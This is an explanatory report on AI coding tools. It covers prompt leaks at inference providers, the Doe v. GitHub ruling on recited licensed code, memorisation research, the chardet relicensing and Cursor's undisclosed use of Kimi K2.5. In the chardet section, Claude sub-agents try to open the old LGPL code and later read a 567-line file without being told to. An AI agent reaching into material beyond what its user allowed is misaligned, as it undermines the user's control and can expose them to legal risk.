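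A direct contract doesn't protect against a breach at the provider. Large US providers also returned to open links in Dragos's tests, one of them more than two months after a single request to its search service. It can also be hard to tell which company runs the model. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some Notion AI chats. Many of the Notion users who wrote them had probably never heard of Fireworks.

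Customers who need a router can pin the route by choosing the exact provider themselves, which Rašić considers essential. On OpenRouter, developers can also set `provider.zdr` to true and change `provider.data_collection` from `allow` to `deny`. Turning off training alone excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. Pinning makes a product less reliable, since Heron would stop working whenever its one provider was down. It also controls only the part of the route visible to the router, so it would not have stopped a chosen provider from secretly forwarding prompts to somebody else.

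Hardware-attested inference lets customers check what software is running on the provider's machine. The model runs in an enclave, a protected part of the computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key built into the chip. Heron can compare this hash with that of a published program it trusts and, if they match, encrypt the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. A thief who intercepted the prompt as it reached the provider would get only unreadable text, and so would a router, as long as Heron encrypts the prompt before the router receives it.

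In November an intruder got past this kind of protection at NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference. The intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran the models, to take control of it on one server. Prompts were readable there because SGLang has to read them to process them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed confidential requests on November 8. Attestation shows which program is running but, like a signature on a package, does not show whether the program has a flaw. It would still have helped against the marketplace sellers, who had access only to the requests they relayed.

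Running a model on one's own computer keeps prompts away from inference providers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams running models locally makes sense only for their most sensitive work. A machine of that size can't hold a model like Kimi K3 in memory, and customers can't self-host closed models. The settings also need checking, because Ollama, a free program for running models locally, has a cloud mode that sends the work to other computers.

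Dragos recommends that customers plant their own canary tokens. Heron's makers could send each provider a few test requests a day, each containing a different fake key, and investigate if anyone used one. They should keep these requests separate from customers' requests, because an agent that finds a key in its prompt might try it and cause a false alarm. This method would warn them only after a theft, and only if the thief tried a key. But the three breached providers had noticed nothing themselves, so even a late warning would have helped their customers.

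However a prompt leaks, it does less damage if it contains no passwords, keys or private links. Heron could replace these with placeholders before sending a request. It can't do the same with the customer's source code, because the model has to read the code to change it.

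## GitHub Copilot: licensed code in training data, outputs and weights

Models learn to program from billions of lines of public code, much of it licensed, and they sometimes output passages of that code without the licence. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over this. The case led to an appellate ruling nearly four years later. In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calls it the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open-source code.

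### The complaint

Copilot, which GitHub launched in 2021, suggests code while a programmer works. According to the complaint, which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals summarises in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Copilot's training data included "all available public GitHub repositories". Open-source licences commonly require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence. The anonymous plaintiffs allege that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code "essentially verbatim" without any of these.

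The plaintiffs did not sue for copyright infringement. *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), by the law firm Skadden, explains that their code was freely available under broad licences, which ruled out some infringement claims. That can't be the whole reason, because a US appeals court held in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright.

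The plaintiffs' main claim was under section 1202 of the DMCA, the law that Anthropic and Meta invoked in their takedown notices to GitHub. Section 1202 prohibits removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, and distributing works knowing that somebody has removed it. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation. The plaintiffs assumed that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one offending output, and that each output violated the section in three ways. That would mean 3.6 million violations and at least $9 billion in damages.

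In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed many other claims, including, according to Knowing Machines, fraud, negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of GitHub's privacy policy. On June 24, 2024, he also dismissed the DMCA claim because the plaintiffs had not properly alleged that Copilot's output was identical to their code. But he let them pursue a claim that the companies had broken open-source licences, which the plaintiffs treat as contracts. Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* mentions only this contract claim, while the appeals court counts two.

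### What the appeals court had to decide

The issue on appeal was whether section 1202 applies only to identical copies. If it does, an author would have no claim under that section when Copilot reproduces a 40-line function without the author's notice but renames one variable.

Four groups of publishers and authors, including the Authors Guild and the publishers' association STM, supported the programmers. STM argues that the statute doesn't contain the word "identical" and that requiring identical copies conflicts with copyright treaties the United States has signed. The practical argument is also strong, because text is easy to alter and a rule that requires identical copies protects least against people who make small changes to disguise a copy.

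The Authors Alliance, two technology trade groups, a group of law professors, and the users' rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Public Knowledge supported GitHub and OpenAI. EFF (2025) argued that the section covers removing notices from an existing work, not leaving them off a new one. On the plaintiffs' reading, anyone who writes something similar to an older work could owe thousands of dollars for not naming the older work's author, even if the similarity was legal.

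At the hearing on February 11, 2026, the judges asked how to draw the legal lines (Bloomberg Law, *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit*, 2026) and doubted that the programmers had shown any injury (Miller and Robertson, *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical*, 2026). Without an injury, or a substantial risk of one, the court could not have considered the DMCA question.

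### The ruling of September 2026

In the opinion, dated September 16, Judge Eric Miller found that the programmers had plausibly alleged such a risk, but the court rejected their DMCA claim. Plaintiffs must allege that somebody removed or altered the information "from copies of existing protected works", according to a passage that CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes. The plaintiffs themselves say that Copilot generates new code that never had a notice. Miller wrote that a person who makes a new work without one "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything".

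This test depends on whether somebody removed a notice, not on whether the two works are identical. CCIA, one of the trade groups that supported GitHub, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A plaintiff who could show how the notice disappeared might therefore win even if the copy had a few changes.

The distinction is easy to accept when Copilot's output loosely resembles an older program, but harder to accept for the near-verbatim examples in the complaint. To the original author, those look as if somebody had copied the file and deleted the first ten lines.

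The programmers also argued that the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers hadn't raised it properly, writing that their "complaint is not about training. It just isn't". Other plaintiffs can still make the argument because the court didn't rule on it.

Karen Sandler, director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that "it's very easy to overread this decision" and pointed out that the opinion leaves open whether generating the code infringes copyright. Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative noted that the licence claim is still before the district court. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, nevertheless counts the ruling as a win for programmers, because they too could have faced claims under the broader reading.

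The ruling also matters to AI companies outside the software business. Anthropic cited it the next day in its defence against a DMCA claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

### How a model comes to repeat code

A model generates code one token at a time, computing how likely each possible next token is. It does not copy from stored program files, so it repeats a passage only if it picks the original token at every step.

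Forty lines of code might contain 400 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 400 right is 0.9^400, which is practically zero. At 99% per token it is about 1.8%, and at 99.9% it is about 67%. A model is therefore unlikely to repeat a long passage exactly unless it gives almost every correct token a probability close to 100%. That usually happens only if the model has memorised the passage, or if the code is so conventional that most programmers would write it the same way.

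Repetition in the training data is the main cause of memorisation. Programmers copy useful functions into their own projects, so the same function may appear in the training data hundreds of times. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a sequence with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as one with a single copy. Removing duplicates before training therefore greatly reduces memorisation, though lightly edited copies are harder to find.

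Longer prompts can also draw out more memorised text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether they continued it exactly. A model with 6 billion parameters did so for 33% of the test passages after a prompt of 50 tokens, and for 65% after 450. The researchers deliberately included many passages with duplicates, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones from the same family.

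Two early Copilot incidents fit this explanation. In July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher showed Copilot reproducing a famous square-root routine from the game Quake III, including the swear words in its comments, and then adding the wrong licence. That routine is all over the internet. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer science professor, got Copilot to output large parts of his copyleft-licensed matrix library. The prompt included "cs_", the prefix of the library's function names. Few other programs use that prefix, so it pointed the model to his library.

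An agent's prompts are often much longer than either of these. If Heron's context already contains half of an open-source file and the customer asks for the rest, the model has hundreds of distinctive tokens to continue from.

### How often it happens

In 2021, before Copilot's full release, GitHub researcher Albert Ziegler measured how often it recited code from its training data. He examined 453,780 Python suggestions that GitHub employees had received and found 41 cases, about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool. Most were pieces of code that many people had copied, and Copilot tended to produce them when a file was nearly empty. Ziegler's method ignored short matches, and GitHub had an interest in a low number.

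The benchmark LiCoEval (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave 14 models descriptions of functions from real open-source projects and checked for answers so similar to existing code that they were unlikely to have been written independently. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of the answers met that standard. Most models failed to give the licence accurately when asked, and they did worst on copyleft code, where mistakes have the most serious consequences.

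These percentages are much higher than GitHub's, probably because the prompts described functions that already existed. A customer who asks Heron for a payment form isn't deliberately describing a published function. The 2024 models are also several generations old. Newer ones write whole features, which gives them more chances to repeat code from their training data, but better filtering of that data may have reduced the rate per function.

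Even a low rate of recitation matters for a widely used agent. If Heron's customers accepted a million suggestions a month and the 2021 rate still applied, about 90 would be recited code. The average customer would probably never receive one, but Heron's makers could expect about three a day.

A model's answer about a function's licence is not reliable evidence of where the code came from. The licence text is at the top of a file or in a separate file, often far from the function, so the model learns only a weak link between them. When people copy a function into projects with other licences, the training data also contains conflicting licences for the same code.

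### Whether weights contain copies

If a model can reproduce a program, its weights may count in law as containing a copy of that program. Anyone who distributes the weights could then also be distributing the program, even if nobody ever prompts the model to output it. Two European courts reached different conclusions on this question in November 2025.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had output in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the whole of the training data. On November 11 the court ruled that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court held that it did not matter that the parameters only encode probabilities,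 since people could make the lyrics appear with ordinary technical means. It found the lyrics too long and complex for the output to be a coincidence.

German law, following a European directive, lets companies copy works to analyse text and data. The court held that this exception covers the copies needed to prepare and carry out the analysis, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the user who wrote the prompt. The judgment wasn't final, and OpenAI said it disagreed with it.

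A week earlier, on November 4, the English High Court had ruled on Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that it had happened in the United Kingdom. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an electronic file such as a model could count as an "article" under the rule on importing infringing copies, but found that this model was not an infringing copy because it had never stored Getty's pictures. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

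The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court considered nine texts that the model could output almost word for word. In London, Getty argued only that making the weights would have infringed copyright if done in the UK, not that the weights stored its photographs. The English judge therefore had no reason to decide what would follow if a model did contain a recognisable copy.

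Technical evidence suggests that a model's weights can contain much of one work and hardly any of another. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested how well open-weight models could continue passages from books. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. It could reproduce almost nothing from many less famous books.

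By the Munich court's reasoning, a company that puts a code model on Hugging Face could be distributing copies of any programs the model has memorised. The same would apply to Heron's makers if they shipped an open-weight model to customers in Germany. The makers of a closed model would be in a better position, because they don't distribute the weights and can filter the output. Adding a notice for every memorised program would hardly solve the problem, since nobody has a complete list of those programs.

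### The chardet rewrite

People can also use a model to replace licensed code on purpose. chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs use a library but keeps changes to the library itself under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, says it is downloaded more than 130 million times a month.

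Chardet's licence kept it out of Python's standard library, which accepts only permissively licensed code. In 2021 Blanchard wrote that there was no way to change the licence (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). On March 2, 2026, he released version 7.0.0, a rewrite by Claude, under the permissive MIT licence. The rewrite took five days, kept the same name and interface, and was 41 times as fast as version 6.

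Pilgrim, who had withdrawn from the internet in 2011, objected two days later. Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the LGPL code and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

### What a clean room proves

Copyright forbids copying a program's code, but not writing the same code independently, and it doesn't protect what the program does. In a clean-room rewrite, the people who study the original are kept separate from those who write the new program, so if the two programs turn out similar, the company can show that its programmers had no opportunity to copy. The law doesn't require a clean room. A company without one can still win a copyright case, but it has to rely on a comparison of the programs showing that its code contains no protected parts of the original.

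Blanchard tried to imitate this method by writing the requirements and having Claude program from them in an empty repository. But Blanchard knew the old code very well, and it was also in Claude's training data. Blanchard later tested Claude's memory by asking it to describe chardet without looking anything up. Claude explained the old design in detail, but left out several components and invented names for values that have none in the source.

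In a clean-room rewrite, a company can choose programmers who haven't read the original code, and a programmer who has read it can testify about it. Nobody can question a model this way, and it is hard to find one trained without any code from a popular open-source library. Instructing the model not to use LGPL code doesn't remove that code from its weights. Copying then has to be judged from the output, which a clean room is meant to avoid.

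The rewrite was also less separate from the old code than Blanchard first said. In the reply that Corbet quotes, Blanchard wrote that the work had started "with no access to the old source tree". The session logs, which Blanchard later reviewed and published, show several exceptions. On the first day, one of Claude's sub-agents tried to open the old code, and Blanchard refused permission. Blanchard then told Claude to use three other files from the old project, saying they were almost entirely Blanchard's own work.

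On February 27, sub-agents read all 567 lines of the old file universaldetector.py without being told to, so those lines were in the model's input while it wrote code for compatibility with version 6. Claude had already finished the part that detects encodings, which limits the harm. The project's Git history attributes 510 of the lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim.

### Measuring the similarity

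Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag, a tool universities use to find plagiarism in programming exercises. It ignores formatting and variable names. Versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 had an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%.

The 0.04% average is nearly useless as evidence because the two versions differ so much in length. JPlag bases its average on the combined length of both programs and its maximum on the shorter one. Version 6 had about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables, and version 7 has about 4,000. Even if every line of version 7 came from version 6, only 8,000 of the roughly 297,000 lines in the two programs would match (4,000 in each), for an average of 2.7%. The comparison of versions 5.2 and 6.0 shows the same effect, with an average of 3.30% and a maximum of 80.05%. The maximum of 1.30% does support Blanchard, as does the 0.65% maximum for a comparison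 with Pilgrim's version 1.0.

Even a correct similarity score can miss derived code. Corbet notes that a Lisp translation of chardet would score very low, although most people would consider it derived from the original. Copying a program's structure can also infringe copyright in some circumstances. Blanchard has a better argument on this point, because the design changed too. The old program ran many detectors in parallel and chose the result with the highest confidence, while the new one passes the text through 12 steps in sequence.

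Some identical material remains, such as a table for replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones. Each mark has only one sensible replacement, so copyright is unlikely to protect that choice.

Richard Fontana, an expert on open-source licences, saw no current basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, since nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in it. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. That seems the best reading of the available evidence, though a court would examine the two programs in more detail than any similarity score can capture. Much of the anger may have arisen because Blanchard kept the old library's name for its replacement. Corbet suspects that a new library called "detectchar" would have upset far fewer people.

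On March 24 Blanchard changed the licence again, to 0BSD, which doesn't require users to keep a copyright notice. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) applies the change to all earlier 7.x versions, and its entry for 7.0.0 now lists 0BSD, although the original entry announced the MIT licence. The new licence was still in place in August 2026. Meeker reads the switch as a way to avoid the question of whether anyone owns the copyright in AI-written code. If nobody does, nobody can enforce the MIT licence's notice requirement. Neither licence would be valid if chardet 7 were derived from the LGPL code, because Blanchard can't give away other people's rights.

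A packager for the Linux distribution Fedora wrote that the project could keep version 6.0.0 for quite a while. Companies that update their libraries automatically may have received version 7 without noticing its new licence.

### Forty copyleft lines in a closed product

Suppose an engineer at Heron's makers asks a coding agent for a function to rearrange a large table of numbers. The agent returns 40 lines that closely match code in a library under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The tests pass, and the code goes into Heron, a closed-source program. If the 40 lines are protected by copyright and Heron's makers distribute them, the GPL requires them to offer the source of the whole program under the same licence.

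A similarity filter can block the code before the engineer sees it. Copilot's filter compares each suggestion, with some of the surrounding code, against public code on GitHub and can block matches of about 150 characters or more. Forty copied lines are far longer than that. But the filter can't match code that isn't in its index, and it may miss copies with small changes. Tim Davis reported that Copilot had produced the matrix code with the filter on. Heron's engineer may also be using an agent without such a filter.

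Code referencing shows the match instead of hiding it, and lists the repositories that contain the code and their licences. The engineer can then comply with the terms or ask for different code. However, the list can mislead. If 30 people have copied a GPL function into MIT-licensed projects without permission, the engineer may see 30 MIT entries and one GPL entry, and only the GPL entry is correct. The code that models memorise most easily is also the most likely to have been copied under the wrong licence.

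Licence scanning happens later, in the pipeline. The simplest scanners read a program's declared list of outside packages and look up their licences. They would find nothing here, because the agent pasted the lines into Heron's own file. A snippet scanner checks the code itself. It might hash every run of five consecutive lines and search for those hashes in a database of open-source code.

Forty lines contain 36 runs of five consecutive lines. If the engineer edits lines 10 and 25, each edit changes the five runs that include that line, and the other 26 still match. But if the engineer changes every fifth line, which is only eight lines, no run matches. Good scanners use shorter runs and ignore variable names, which catches more copies but also flags more code that any programmer might have written. A person has to check those results.

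A vendor's indemnity is a promise to pay if somebody sues, and it doesn't detect copied code. Microsoft announced in September 2023 that it would cover commercial customers against claims over the output of its Copilot products if they had used the built-in filters. GitHub's 2023 Copilot terms excluded claims over code that differed from the suggestion, customers who hadn't turned on all the filters, and customers without reasonable review practices. Programmers often edit suggestions, so the first exclusion could matter a great deal. Heron's makers would have to check their current contract and keep a record of what the agent originally suggested.

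Even a generous indemnity pays only for legal fees and damages. It doesn't give Heron's makers permission to use the 40 lines, and a court could still order them to stop distributing the product. The most useful combination is probably a filter or code referencing while the engineer works, a snippet scan before release, and the indemnity for anything those checks miss.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling helps Heron's makers only a little. If the agent never produced the library's notice, the missing notice alone doesn't violate section 1202 under the new test. But if the agent opened the library's file, copied it into the project and then deleted the notice, someone could argue that it removed the notice from an existing copy. The ruling also doesn't protect Heron's makers against an ordinary copyright infringement claim.

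If a scan finds the lines before release, replacing them takes little work. The engineer should describe what the function has to do and have the agent rewrite it without the old version in its input. The same model may have memorised the library and produce the same 40 lines, so the replacement needs a scan too. If Heron has already shipped, the remedy depends on the licence version. Version 3 of the GPL restores a first-time violator's rights if they fix the problem within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice. Version 2 has no such period, so Heron's makers might have to ask the copyright holders for their rights back.

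## Cursor's Composer 2: licence terms attached to model weights

Model weights have their own licences, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model has to follow the terms even if the model never repeats anyone's code. On March 19, 2026, the coding startup Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its coding agent. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the release as an attempt to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3, but didn't say so.

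Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credits the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text, so a careful reader could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an older model, which the post doesn't name.

### The name in the traffic

A developer called Fynn found the name within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that could read it, much as cereblab later did with Grok Build. One request contained this model identifier:

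```text
accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

Anysphere makes Cursor. "k2p5" is K2.5 with a "p" for the point, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a model good scores on the tasks it attempted. "0317" is probably March 17, two days before the launch, and "fast" matches the quicker variant that Cursor sells. Fynn wrote, "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," and suggested that Cursor could at least have renamed it.

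An identifier is only a label and does not prove a model's origin, but Cursor had no obvious reason to put another company's name on its own model. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection the same day. Cursor quickly blocked the kind of interception Fynn had used.

The word "just" was unfair, though. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives Composer 2 a score of 61.3 on Cursor's internal coding benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's test but 73.0 by Moonshot's own figures. The gain on Terminal-Bench, also public, was clear by either measure. Composer 2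 scored 61.7, and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 in Cursor's test and 50.8 by Moonshot's figures.

### What the two companies said

Moonshot's staff reportedly first questioned on X whether Cursor had complied with the licence. By March 20, Moonshot was congratulating Cursor. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by the inference provider Fireworks AI, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Robinson similarly said that Cursor was following the licence through its inference partner's terms. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have named the Kimi base in its launch post.

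Cursor has since named Kimi as the base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the Kimi team, and *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's May announcement of the next version, says that the new version uses the same base. The original launch post still didn't mention Kimi in early April, although by then it linked to the technical report, which does.

### The display clause

Kimi K2.5's licence is the permissive MIT licence with one added sentence. That sentence applies to commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof" and either earn over $20 million a month or attract over 100 million active users a month. Their makers must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" on the user interface. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* has the full licence text for the earlier Kimi K2. A reader's comment in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual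 SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the same added sentence with the name changed to "Kimi K2.5".

*Cursor Ships Composer 2* reports that Cursor reached an annualised revenue of $2 billion in February 2026 and had over a million daily users. An annualised figure is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so dividing by twelve recovers roughly what Cursor earned that month:

$2,000 million ÷ 12 ≈ $167 million

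That revenue is more than eight times the threshold. Cursor probably had far fewer than 100 million users, but the clause applies if either condition is met, so the revenue is enough.

The revenue threshold applies to the product that uses the model, and that product is Cursor, so the full $167 million counts. Cursor could object that it also sells access to other companies' models, and that Composer 2 brought in only part of that revenue. On that reading, Composer 2 would cross the threshold once it accounted for 12% of the total. The clause also covers derivative works and sets no minimum share, so it applies even though Kimi accounted for only a quarter of the computing power.

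If only the public licence applied, Cursor had to display the name Moonshot required. A user on Cursor's forum made this point in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoting the clause and asking why the company had left the name out. The later blog posts don't settle the matter, because the clause requires the name to appear on the user interface.

A company can also cross such a threshold without changing its software. Suppose Heron runs on Kimi K2.5 and earns $12 million a month when its makers check the licence and correctly conclude that they don't need the label. If revenue grows by 10% a month, it passes $21 million six months later, and the same version of Heron now breaks the terms. Somebody therefore has to keep comparing the revenue with the clause after release.

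### Why crossing the threshold doesn't prove a breach

The owner of a work can license it to different people on different terms, so Moonshot may have given Fireworks a separate licence that lets its customers use Kimi K2.5 without displaying the name. In that case Cursor broke no terms, however much it earned. If Fireworks passed on the public terms, Cursor should have displayed the name from the first day. Fireworks couldn't have waived this requirement itself, because Moonshot had set it.

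The contracts aren't public, and Moonshot said in its statement that the access was authorised but didn't mention the label. VentureBeat's article calls the use "commercially licensed" but ends by suggesting that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement.

Moonshot described access through a hosted platform, but a full copy of the weights must also have existed outside Fireworks. According to Cursor's technical report, Cursor ran the continued pretraining itself. During reinforcement learning, a separate training cluster updated the weights and sent the changes through cloud storage to Fireworks, which ran the model to produce attempts at coding tasks. An agreement that covered only hosted use might not cover the outside copy, and the obvious permission for it would then be the public licence, including its label requirement. The partnership may well have covered the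 copy as well. Either way, Moonshot's public approval makes a lawsuit over Composer 2 unlikely.

The label would also have told Cursor's customers where the model came from, which some of them care about for reasons other than copyright. In a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products without any sign of its origin. Composer 2 fits that description well, though the report isn't neutral, because the committees regard Chinese AI as a strategic threat. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor said in May that it was already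 training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

### How often terms disappear

Cursor's engineers knew which model they were using, but developers who get a model further down the supply chain may never see its original licence terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often those terms are missing from applications that use a model.

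Jewitt and colleagues collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face. They then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. A mention might only be a comment, so a program analysed each file to check whether the code loaded the model. This left 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 models. They identified each repository's licences with a scanning tool, sorted all the licences into categories, and applied a table of rules for which categories conflict.

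By these rules, 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository were in conflict. The paper describes this as the share of steps at which permissive terms replaced restrictive ones. That is very nearly right, since excluding the few conflicts of other kinds gives about 34%. In 109,214 cases, a model with a special machine-learning licence, such as one that forbids certain uses, appeared in a repository with a permissive licence.

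The violation rate depends almost entirely on how one judges those 109,214 cases. Jewitt and colleagues count them as violations because such licences commonly require an application to pass on the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. The rate fell to 3.2% when they applied the European Union's compatibility rules instead, and to 1.1% with the rules from an earlier study. Removing these cases from their own count would leave 5.3%.

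The strict rule makes sense for an application that includes the weights. Many don't include them. A typical repository contains a line like this:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("some-lab/restricted-model")
```

When somebody runs the program, this line downloads the weights from the lab's page, under the lab's terms. The MIT licence in the repository covers the programmer's code, and nobody has relicensed the model. The 35.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers broke a licence. It is better evidence that people who check only an application's licence often get no warning about the model's. The study also covers only fairly popular models and Python code, and any wrong labels on Hugging Face carry over into its results.

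*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit from the same university, checked for the licence documents themselves. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, 95.8% didn't include the licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications that used the models. Where a model had both, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice.

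According to the audit, a missing licence text can leave a model under ordinary copyright, so that nobody but the author may use it. That seems too pessimistic when the owner has labelled the model "MIT", since the label is good evidence that the owner meant to allow its use. Developers still have a practical problem, because they can't pass on a notice the owner never included. The figure for applications has the same weakness as the earlier study's figure, because a program that downloads a model at run time isn't distributing a copy of it.

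### Where the terms go

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, finds that licences change between models and their derivatives. Google's Gemma licence, which restricts some uses, most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not. The study suggests that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Some of the changes probably happen without anyone deciding to make them.

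Fine-tuning software, which trains an existing model a little further, usually saves the new weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer in an empty folder, without the original model's licence. When filling in the licence field on Hugging Face, a busy developer may choose the licence they use for their own code.

Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them. The merged model may be subject to the licences of both original models, but each model in the study has only one licence label. If one licence forbids commercial use and the other requires users to display a name, no standard label covers both terms.

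Converting a model to another format has a similar effect. A repository with a dozen files, including the licence, may become a single GGUF file. That format can store the licence's name, but the person converting the model has to enter it correctly, and people often share these files without the page that described them.

With hosted access, the customer doesn't receive any files. Heron's programmers would type a model name into a setting and start sending requests. They would have accepted the host's terms of service when they opened the account, but those terms may only link to the model's licence. Companies that record each model's licence in a bill of materials need to include hosted models too.

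### Evidence of a base model

If a model's label and licence are missing, people have to infer its ancestry from the model itself. How well they can do this depends on whether they have the weights.

Somebody who has both sets of weights can compare them parameter by parameter. Training normally starts from random values, so two models trained separately show almost no correlation, while further training changes a model's existing values only a little. For example, if three parameters of a base model are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, they might be 0.51, −0.19 and 0.10 in a fine-tuned copy, but −0.10, 0.30 and 0.45 in an unrelated model. A match this close across several billion parameters can't be an accident. A person who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison by reordering or rescaling parts of the model without changing its answers, but investigators can look for patterns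 that survive such changes.

Cursor never published Composer 2's weights, so outsiders couldn't run this test. But they can sometimes study a closed model's tokenizer, because many services report how many tokens a request used. An investigator could send a few hundred unusual strings, such as rare Chinese words, misspelt code and rows of punctuation, and compare the counts with those from Kimi's public tokenizer. If every count matched, the two models would almost certainly share a tokenizer. However, developers also borrow tokenizers for models they train from scratch, so a match would make shared weights more likely but wouldn't prove them.

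A secret-phrase watermark, of the kind Mistral might have put in Miqu, can also serve as a fingerprint. Further training could weaken or erase it, so a model without the fingerprint could still be built on the watermarked weights. Asking the model who made it is even less reliable, because a model may call itself Kimi after training on Kimi's answers.

An identifier like the one Fynn found is easy to read but also easy to change. If Cursor had renamed the model before launch, the request would have revealed nothing about Kimi. The public found out so quickly because Cursor overlooked the identifier and then confirmed that it had used Kimi. A company that renamed its model and denied using another one would be much harder to catch, unless a court made it hand over the weights.

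### Whether copyright protects weights

All these licences assume that the developer owns something others need permission to copy, which isn't certain for model weights. Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA's weights, while the maker of a larger version of Miqu argued that nobody can own numbers that a machine produced. No leading court decision has settled the question.

The first argument against copyright protection for model weights is that US courts require a human author, and a training program, not a person, sets each parameter. The cost of training is not grounds for copyright either, because the Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone is not enough.

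Developers can reply that people choose the data, the model's design and its training goals, and that a photograph has a human author even though a camera records the image. They can also point out that US law protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result. The comparison with photographs is the weaker of the two, because a photographer can roughly foresee the picture, while no developer could predict a single one of Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters.

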